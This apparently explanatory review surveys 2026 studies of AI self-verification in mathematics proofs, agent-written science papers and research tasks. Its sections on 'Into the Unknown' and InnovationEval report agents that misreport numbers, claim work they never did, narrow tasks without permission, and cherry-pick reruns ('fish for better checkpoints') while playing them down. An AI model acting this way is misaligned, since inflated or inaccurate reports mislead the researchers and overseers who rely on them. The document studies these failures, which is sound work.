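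They found that when the model checked the finished proof separately from the reasoning that produced it, it caught flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. *QED* (2026), another proof system, also separates its prover from its verifier, because sharing context had led to circular reasoning. Both reports support using a fresh reader, which Brilliant downgraded to a rule of thumb, but neither isolates its effect from the rest of the loop.

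Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, and Deep Think alone scored lower at every amount of computing the researchers tried. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Deep Think's best score was about 38% and Aletheia's was about 46%, according to a chart from Google DeepMind (2026). Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of these exercises, but more than 82% of its answers were right. A mathematician with little time for checking may well prefer a system that reports failure to one that always answers.

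FirstProof provided a cleaner test because its ten problems came from mathematicians' own unpublished research, so models couldn't look up the solutions. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with different base models. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Experts judged four of the six correct in one run and five in the other, although two of the seven experts disagreed about one of those five. Three of the 12 solutions therefore failed. One had a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one was based on a misreading of the problem. Each of the six problems had a correct solution in at least one run, but experts had to identify it.

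### How 212 approved answers became 13

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 problems that the site listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians graded the answers that passed Aletheia's verifier.

| Outcome | Number |
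|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Answers that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |

68.5% of the gradable answers were wrong despite the verifier's approval, and only 6.5% correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant area and worked quickly, so a few of their rejections may have been mistaken.

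A verifier that catches most wrong answers could still have passed the 137 flawed ones, because most of the open problems were beyond Aletheia and nearly all of its drafts must have been wrong. Suppose Aletheia found correct proofs for 70 of the 700 problems and the verifier passed 63 of them. The verifier would then have had to pass only 137 of the 630 wrong answers, or 22%, for about two thirds of the answers it passed to be wrong, as observed.

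The loop itself also lets errors through. It stops at the first approval, so each revision that fails to fix a proof gives the verifier another chance to miss the flaw. If each wrong draft independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten wrong drafts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Another 50 answers were valid proofs of the wrong statement. Some mathematical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions the website used. Other questions contained mistakes that made them too easy. Feng and colleagues also found that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that makes it easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that nobody intended it. A verifier that accepts the same interpretation will find nothing wrong with the proof.

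Problem 75 asks for an infinite network of points and links with two properties. Colouring it so that no two linked points share a colour must take uncountably many colours, and every finite part of it must contain a large group of points with no links between them. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial proof that such a network exists. The website had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had left out a condition on how many points the network may have. Only outside experts noticed that he had intended a different question.

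Even the 13 answers that were on point were mostly not new. Five identified solutions already in print, and in the January count three more turned out to match existing ones. One of those three closely resembled a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The number of apparently new solutions, once nine, was five in January and four by March, after the researchers found an earlier solution to another problem. Checking the proofs more carefully wouldn't have revealed the earlier solutions, because these proofs were correct.

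*QED* had far better results with a model verifier. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. The verifier used GPT-5.5, a newer model than Aletheia's, and mathematicians had proposed the problems from their own research, which probably left less room for misreading. With only 17 acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be around 15%. But the result shows that verifiers that read prose can do better than the Erdős figures.

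### A checker that accepts only formal steps

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A person or model writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. It rejects a step with a gap, however plausible the surrounding text, whereas a verifier that reads prose has to judge whether a step introduced with "clearly" is justified.

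Mathematicians have translated only a small part of the research literature into Lean, so a proof that relies on an untranslated theorem can't just cite it. Formal proofs are also long and hard to read without special training. Huang and Yang worked in ordinary language mainly for these reasons, as did the Aletheia team.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement is the one its writer meant. For example, 3 - 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can produce a theorem about something else. Contradictory conditions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them and Lean will accept the proof. For problem 75, Lean could have certified Aletheia's answer to the flawed question, and it wouldn't have revealed that a solution was already in print.

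Checking the statement still takes much less work than checking the proof. One set of ten AI-generated results came with a list of its twelve main formal statements. The noze paper *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that readers can check the translation by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science, and the company published a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each clause has three variables. Trying every combination of true and false values for *n* variables can take 2ⁿ attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest cases, needing at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant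 *c* > 0.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for *n* variables and *m* clauses, as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where O hides constant factors. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*, however small. The hypothesis is therefore false.

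The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, so someone had to check whether it was enough. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the formal statement and confirmed that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound that still grows more slowly than any exponential. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the refutation matters for theory but doesn't speed up any real calculation.

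When a verifier checks proofs written in prose, every extra attempt gives a flawed proof another chance to pass. With an exact checker such as Lean, a system can make thousands of attempts without making it more likely that an invalid proof is accepted. Once Lean has accepted a proof, later revisions can't replace it with a worse one unless someone discards it. But Lean can't supply the idea needed to repair a failed proof. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in an earlier release that month, which included some Lean proofs, OpenAI's AI had solved less than 10% of the problems it was given.

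Lean's check also didn't make the refutation understandable. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable". Impagliazzo, Paturi and MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams worked on a clearer version before the public release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument simpler. A month later, Cook (2026) described another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

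## Follow-up science papers written and reviewed by the same agent

Research papers have no exact checker like the one Lean provides for proofs. Checking a paper means comparing its description of the experiments, methods and results with the code and the records. An agent that has just written a paper has all of these, so it could make the comparison itself. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents the opportunity to do so.

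### The task and the review loop

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, the scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up and set the conditions it had to meet. One follow-up was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Claude Opus 5 turned the proposals into detailed instructions and grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The instructions included every condition, so the agents knew what the grader would look for.

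Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, a powerful computer and no time limit. It had to hand in a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. In early trials, agents often stopped before finishing, so whenever an agent ended its session, the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace and had it assess its own work. Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop. The researchers repeated it until the agent judged its paper complete, up to a maximum of five times.

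This is self-review but not intrinsic self-correction, because the agent could open any log and rerun any experiment. It received no outside verdict on whether the paper met the conditions.

GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, graded every submission four times. An item passed if at least three of the four gradings passed it. The items fall into three groups:

- Integrity items ask whether the paper describes the work truthfully, for example whether its numbers match the logs.
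- Completeness items ask whether all the required files and sections are there.
- Sufficiency items ask whether the results meet the scientist's standard.

A valid paper had to pass every item in all three groups.

### The results

None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed (%) | Completeness and sufficiency items passed (%) |
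|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7 | 74.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4 | 44.3 |

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent never did. Cruder cheating was rare, with only two papers presenting hard-coded results as computed ones.

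Many of the mismatches are small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the judge's verdicts, gives typical examples, such as a paper that claims 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320, or ten repeats of an experiment that the agent ran nine times. An agent could find such errors by comparing its paper with its own logs.

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed the integrity check but fell short of the scientist's standard. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, and 83 missed scientific targets.

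### A checker that copied the mistake

To find out why the agents had accepted such papers, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and looked for three behaviours:

- In 58 runs, they found lenient self-verification, where the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.
- In 34, they found insufficient backtracking, where the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it.
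- In 21, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

In one run, Claude Fable 5's task was to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing a mathematical function called its kernel. It planned to test four kernels at each of two settings, *n*ₖ = 6 and *n*ₖ = 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included the four kernels only at *n*ₖ = 7. Later it wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher, so it would fail to detect the missing *n*ₖ = 6 experiments every time it ran.

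The agent needed to know whether all the planned experiments had finished, but its checker looked only at the experiments in the launcher. Those had all finished, so the checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete and no missing outputs. It would have reported every run complete however many planned experiments the launcher had left out.

Near the end, the agent announced "a complete fresh verification pass with hard evidence for every item". It reran the same checker, got 41 out of 41 again, and declared that no experiments were outstanding. Repeated approvals are worthless when they share a blind spot, and here the blind spot was in the checking program rather than in the model's judgment. The agent could have avoided it by comparing the results with the plan, which was still in its workspace.

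*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that work at a computer's command line. It examines 35 reports in which agents certified their own work and concludes that checking can't replace having the right criterion to check against. In three other failures, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test. Each time, the grader then failed the item the agent had dismissed.

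### Other ways to pass one's own check

Some agents checked whether their papers looked finished. Claude Opus 4.8, working on a model of molecular energies, searched its paper for leftover placeholders, undefined references and formatting errors. It found none and reported that every check passed. Such searches can't show that a paper's claims are true.

In another run, the same model had to test its method on four quantum problems with two hardware layouts, eight cases in all. Its checker listed all eight but tested only the four with the second layout, and the agent then recorded a pass for both layouts. It had skipped two of the computationally demanding runs with the first layout, arguing that their results would be identical to those of runs it already had. The argument may well be right, but the task required records of the actual runs.

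GPT-5.6 Sol reported its failures more candidly but still stopped too soon. It had to design a better way of describing atoms' surroundings for simulations of metals. Its method beat the existing one when part of the data was held back for testing, but did worse when fitted to all the data. The method also missed the target for learning from fewer examples and did worse on all three additional metals. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these results, wrote the paper around them and checked that its records were complete.

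A human scientist might reasonably do the same, since an honest negative result is better than a false positive one. Lee and colleagues say they object to abandoning the objective, not to the negative finding. The difference matters for revision because adding a caveat makes the paper more accurate about its shortcomings but doesn't change the method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports the same habit in another project, where agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and never fundamentally changed their approach.

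The 64 runs behind the counts of 58, 34 and 21 came from only seven of the nine agents. They included none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check. Checking was lenient in all 52 runs by agents that never passed, compared with six of the 12 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the third agent that did. That fits the idea that strict checking produces honest papers, but better models may simply be more likely both to check strictly and to write honest papers. The three models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM) narrowed the task in 12 of 17 runs, while the others did so in 9 of 47.

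The categories also leave room for judgment. The researchers chose them in advance, had Claude Opus 5 propose examples, and checked its proposals. The three checkers initially disagreed on 36 of the 192 decisions.

### What the relaunches repaired

The loop did lead to some corrections. After Claude Opus 4.8 had declared its paper on molecular energies "verified end to end", it read the finished text and noticed that a table listed 17 features where the paper claimed 27. It had added ten features during the work and never updated the table. It reported nine substantive errors that its text searches could not find. But it put the missing features in an appendix, although the task required the full method to appear before the results.

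Claude Opus 5 attempted the same metals task as GPT-5.6 Sol. It first stopped partway through a set of 764 repeated experiments and called the submission complete, but it finished them all after a restart. In a late review, it also corrected an error in its paper's niobium results, this time in the new method's favour. It had written that the method was worse at almost every amount of training data, when it was better at all 19. But the agent missed a claim of a tenfold effect where the measured ratio was about 3.2, even though one of its checks had marked 68 out of 68 numbers as traceable to the logs.

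On a task about choosing where to take the next measurement, Claude Opus 5 declared its paper finished after all 37 checks passed. It later looked at its results separately for each number of measurements. By one measure of error, its method was the worst of the five it compared when there were only 50 or 100 measurements. The paper had mentioned only the largest number, where the method did best. The checks missed this because none of them covered the smaller numbers.

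An agent can also correct an error and then explain the new result wrongly. Claude Fable 5 was studying when a theory of laser beams in plasma breaks down, and it tested whether a change to the model would alter its verdict on any of 136 conditions. The test found no changed verdicts. In its first review, the agent realised that a bug had left half of the comparison empty, fixed it, and found 107. It attributed many of these to a separate rescaling of the modified model. That explanation went unchecked, and according to the audit it was wrong, because the program used one fixed scale for both versions.

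The loop's overall benefit is unknown because every agent had it. A proper test would be to grade each paper after the first session and again after the last, and count the items that the relaunches fixed and broke.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the loop's automated completion check failed much more often for some Claude agents than for others. In one run by Claude Fable 5, the check failed five times because it hit its own step limit, and it never returned a finding about the paper. Each time, the agent repeated its previous checks and got the same results. That run's workspace was also missing reference data needed for the task, and the instructions prohibited making a substitute, so no review could solve this problem.

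Other systems don't let the author decide when the work is finished. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a separate monitor that reopens a run if the agent stops before meeting its requirements. In *Argus* (2026), an independent reviewer refused to accept 43 software tasks as complete, and 34 of them later passed the official tests. Some of the 34 may have been correct when the reviewer refused them, so it's unclear how many passed because of the review.

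### Longer runs were not better

Lee and colleagues tested whether longer runs produced better papers, as would be expected if the agents only needed more time to check their work. They used a statistic called Somers' *D*, which for each paper compares every pair of agents that attempted it. *D* is the share of pairs in which the agent that ran longer passed more items, minus the share in which it passed fewer. It is 1 if the longer run always did better and −1 if it always did worse.

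| Comparison | Integrity items | Completeness and sufficiency items |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, different agents on the same paper | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| Running time, same agent on different papers | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Number of steps, same agent on different papers | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Agents that ran longer than others on the same paper tended to do worse, but this reflects differences between the agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest, took a median of 19.5 hours, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, took 1.3. Among runs by a single agent, the link between running time and performance is close to zero, and the confidence intervals include zero. In a regression by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the link between running time and integrity was strong at first but likewise disappeared once they controlled for differences between agents and tasks.

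However, running time is a poor measure of reviewing, because an agent could run for many hours and check very little. It spends much of that time waiting for experiments, and it may run longer because the task is harder or something has gone wrong. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), agents devoted less of their output to verification than to any other duty and left it until the end, although it was strongly associated with success.

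### Strict grading and the choice of judge

A paper failed if it failed even one integrity item, and the judge assessed an average of about 18 per paper. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each item would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time. Some items were minor. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 ran one comparison method once instead of the required ten times, but that method has no randomness and would have given the same answer every time.

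Lee and colleagues also counted papers that passed at least 90% of the items in a group. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra had 13 honest papers out of 15, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had nine each. The other six agents still had none, so the strict rule doesn't explain the worst scores. Twelve of the 135 papers met the 90% threshold on the scientists' standard for results, four of them by GPT-6 Astra.

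The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the winning contestant, so it may have been lenient with its own papers. The researchers compared its verdicts with the opinions of scientists who read three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. This shows that the judge notices faults, but not that it would recognise a good paper, because a judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with every criticism. Agreement was lower (64%) on criticisms of scientific quality and impact, even among those the grading questions covered. None of the papers the scientists read was by GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison couldn't show whether it had been lenient with itself.

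Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide better evidence on this. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

| Papers by | Number of papers | Integrity items failed by GPT-6 Astra (%) | Integrity items failed by Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
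|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 8 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic models | 13 | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Models with downloadable weights | 9 | 27.6 | 23.9 |

Claude found even fewer faults in the OpenAI papers than GPT-6 Astra did, so favouritism is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude was most lenient with papers by Anthropic's own models, but there were so few papers that the difference could be chance.

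No experts settled the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. The total of 114 failures could be much too high. If Claude had overturned GPT-6 Astra's verdicts at the same rates across all 135 papers, about 84 would still have failed. This estimate is rough because the 30 papers weren't a simple random sample and the two judges ran in different software.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

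A number in a paper can lack support because the agent invented it, or because the agent copied a real result and described it as something else. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results, such as chosen settings. Of the rest, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files, 47 appeared there only as a different quantity, and six didn't appear at all. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real results described as something else.

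One paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files, 0.99920 is the baseline's fidelity. In other cases, papers report a standard deviation as an average error, or the result of a single run as the average of three.

Searching the agent's files for each number is the obvious way to check a paper automatically, but it misses nearly all such errors because a misplaced value still appears somewhere in the files. One paper reports a result of 0.1000, which occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the entry that best fits the sentence is a configuration setting. In the two samples that the researchers labelled, a plain search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

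The problem is worse because a single run's files can contain so many numbers that a wrong value will often match one by chance. To measure this, the researchers added seven to the last decimal place of numbers from the papers, changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, for example. A search still found 88% of these false values somewhere in the files.

That figure also weakens the study's main conclusion. If 88% of deliberately wrong numbers turn up in the files, most invented numbers would too, and the labelling rules would count them as misplaced. Before weighting, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were in the files, almost exactly the share that chance matches alone would produce. Some of the 47 look like coincidences, such as an overhead factor of 1.57 whose only match is a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Others, like the baseline's fidelity, are hard to explain except as real results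 with the wrong label. The study therefore shows that misplaced numbers occur and that a search can't catch them, but it doesn't establish that they outnumber invented ones.

The researchers' alternative is a program that also compares the words around a number. Let *C* be the set of words near the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files, such as its name and the name of its file. The score for the match is

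|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

which rises as the two sets share more words. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten nearby false values. For a sentence about "half-chain entropy" with the value 0.8749, it found an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487 and certified it. It rejected the 0.1000.

Of the 85 numbers the program certified in the labelled sample, 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it certifies only about a third of the properly supported numbers, so most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are also supported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program.

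Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It certified an average of 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although the judge had rated that agent's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked only the headline figures.

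Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into papers directly from their result files instead of retyping them. Several agents already did this. Claude Opus 4.8's paper on molecular energies contained 355 automatically defined values, and a paper by Claude Fable 5 contained 1,077. Yet every paper by these two models failed the integrity check. Automatic insertion prevents copying errors, but the agent still has to choose which result to insert and explain what it means.

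## AI research findings compared with expert work

Most of the agent papers in *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity, which a patient reader can check against the logs. But a reader can't tell from the logs whether a finding is new, or whether specialists would agree that an alleged mistake is real. Judging this requires someone who already knows the answer or the field. In 2026, several such people examined AI findings in machine learning and astrophysics.

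### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could match a recent human discovery. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours on GPUs (the chips that train models) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their gains with SDPO's.

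Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

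Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves randomness, so scores vary between runs of the same method, and the best of many will look good even if the method does nothing. Suppose a useless method's scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows the expected gain from reporting only the best run.

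| Number of runs | Expected gain of the best run (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

Running the winning version again would expose the problem, because its expected gain on a new run is zero. Giving the existing method the same number of attempts would also make the comparison fair.

The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Both models also described their techniques at length without making clear how little those techniques contributed, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A self-review for mistakes would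 have added little, since each model had already noticed the problem and carried on.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, which showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a different change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of these attempts matched the original result.

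Fable 5.1's attempt also shows that an agent will discard good hypotheses along with bad ones if it treats every failed experiment as a refutation. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but dropped it because its experiments came out negative. SDPO works for the people who invented it, so the fault was more likely in Fable 5.1's implementation or experiments than in the idea.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery for comparison, and the models might come closer to matching another. But even if their scores were higher, their inflated claims would be a problem because someone would still have to check every result by hand.

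### Two questions without a published answer

SDPO provided a number to compare with, but many research questions have no such number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied instead on the judgment of people who had worked on the same question. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors then graded its work as a conference reviewer would.

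One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from the data given to TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for GPUs, and full web access.

The AI systems did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers.

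| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and to the writing. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked as a detector, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other, found its methods bizarre and thought its results appeared to come from choices made after the fact. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

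### What the agents' own reviewers caught

Before submitting a paper, each agent could get a review from a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents also had instructions to use three outside AI reviewing tools.

The fresh reader never accepted a draft, and its final reviews came close to what the human experts wrote later.

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Fresh reader's criticism |
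|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list can't separate wordiness from topic |
| Personas | The writing is dense and hedged | One hedged block of 40 lines argues with imaginary reviewers |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that none exists | Six hand-designed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
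| TabPFN | It adds little to earlier work | It largely confirms what people already thought |

Self-review found the important problems, but the agents didn't solve them. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and several expected self-review to catch details and miss the important problems. One reason the agents didn't solve these problems is that the reviews mixed serious flaws with many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Another is that the fresh reader was too lenient. It mostly returned "Weak Reject", which suggests a paper that needs a little more work, when the experts thought the whole approach had failed. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

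The agents usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. In the TabPFN run, ten rounds of review and revision each ended in another "Weak Reject". That agent had tried and dropped six approaches within the first 14 hours, based on small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left but didn't change direction again. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

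Checking did correct errors in individual results. Subagents, the helpers to which the main agents delegated work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agents caught all five. When a second experiment seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. The personas agent ran stronger experiments after its first bad review. It later gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and reported that this overturned its headline claim. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which here means trying to win a good score with a result that the evidence didn't support. These agents were therefore more honest than the ones in InnovationEval, but they produced careful negative papers instead of answers.

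Even a revision of the wording alone had limited success. The first versions were so hard to read that the researchers asked for clearer ones, and the rewritten papers still scored 1 and 2 for clarity.

### How far to trust the rejections

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers who ran the study also acknowledge that several of them are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The fresh reader had no such stake in the outcome, so its agreement with the experts makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections. The agreement doesn't rule out bias, though, because the reader saw no good papers and might reject any paper, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

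The design may also have encouraged negative papers. The agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer, so an agent without a working detector had good reason to write about why detectors don't work.

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Opus on the TabPFN question. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and whenever it stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and sent it back to work. It used real data that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas Opus had mostly created the shifts artificially. But it spent most of its $3,000 budget moving between hypotheses, ran out of money in just over two days, and, like Opus, produced a negative result from experiments that were too small.

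After two pilot runs, the researchers also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to diagnose the failures and change the agents' setup to prevent them from recurring. Its analysis had the same weakness as the research it was supposed to improve. The model made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

### The audit of astrophysics papers

In November 2026, a post on Casey Handmer's X account announced that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in published astrophysics papers, most of them still uncorrected. The exact count was 872. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, responded with *In defense of astrophysics* (2026), which includes assessments by Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia.

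The audit worked in rounds, and the number of papers shrank quickly as the checks became more demanding.

| Round | Papers | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | About 150,000 | Building the collection |
| Screening | 50,269 | Text typical of fake-paper businesses, leftover chatbot phrases, copied passages, retractions and forgotten notes |
| Detailed check | 200 | The most-cited papers |
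| Later pass | 459 | Further papers checked in detail |

The audit covered 50,000 papers, but all 872 alleged errors come from the 659 papers in the last two rounds, an average of 1.3 per paper. Comparing the errors with the full 50,000 would make major errors seem rare. The average of 1.3 implies either that well-known astrophysics papers contain many major errors or that the audit was too quick to call something an error.

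The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues. Larger galaxies contain a higher proportion of elements heavier than helium, and the paper simulates how this relation developed over cosmic time. Astronomers estimate the proportion from a galaxy's light with a conversion formula called a calibration, and different calibrations give different answers. According to the audit, the simulations match the observations only because the paper mixes calibrations for galaxies seen at different times in the past.

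Torrey thought that "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous but not an error, because the paper had evidence for it. He also criticised the audit's proposed correction for being barely readable and for relying on one calibration, which the field generally avoids because all calibrations have known uncertainties. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the claim by Ma and colleagues, since he co-authored a paper that criticises it.

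The audit usefully identified a claim that a specialist also considers generous and that other astronomers have disputed in print. But it wrongly treated a disagreement about how to interpret uncertain data as an error with a correct answer. A model could easily make this mistake if it had the paper and the published criticisms but no information about which calibrations astronomers trust, and the same model might well repeat it in another round of checking.

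The fourth entry is a more mathematical allegation about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to simulate exploding stars. An explosion pushes the surrounding gas outwards in all directions, and in a correct simulation these pushes cancel, so the total momentum stays the same. According to the audit, the method breaks this rule by boosting each neighbouring region's push separately to allow for processes too small for the simulation to show.

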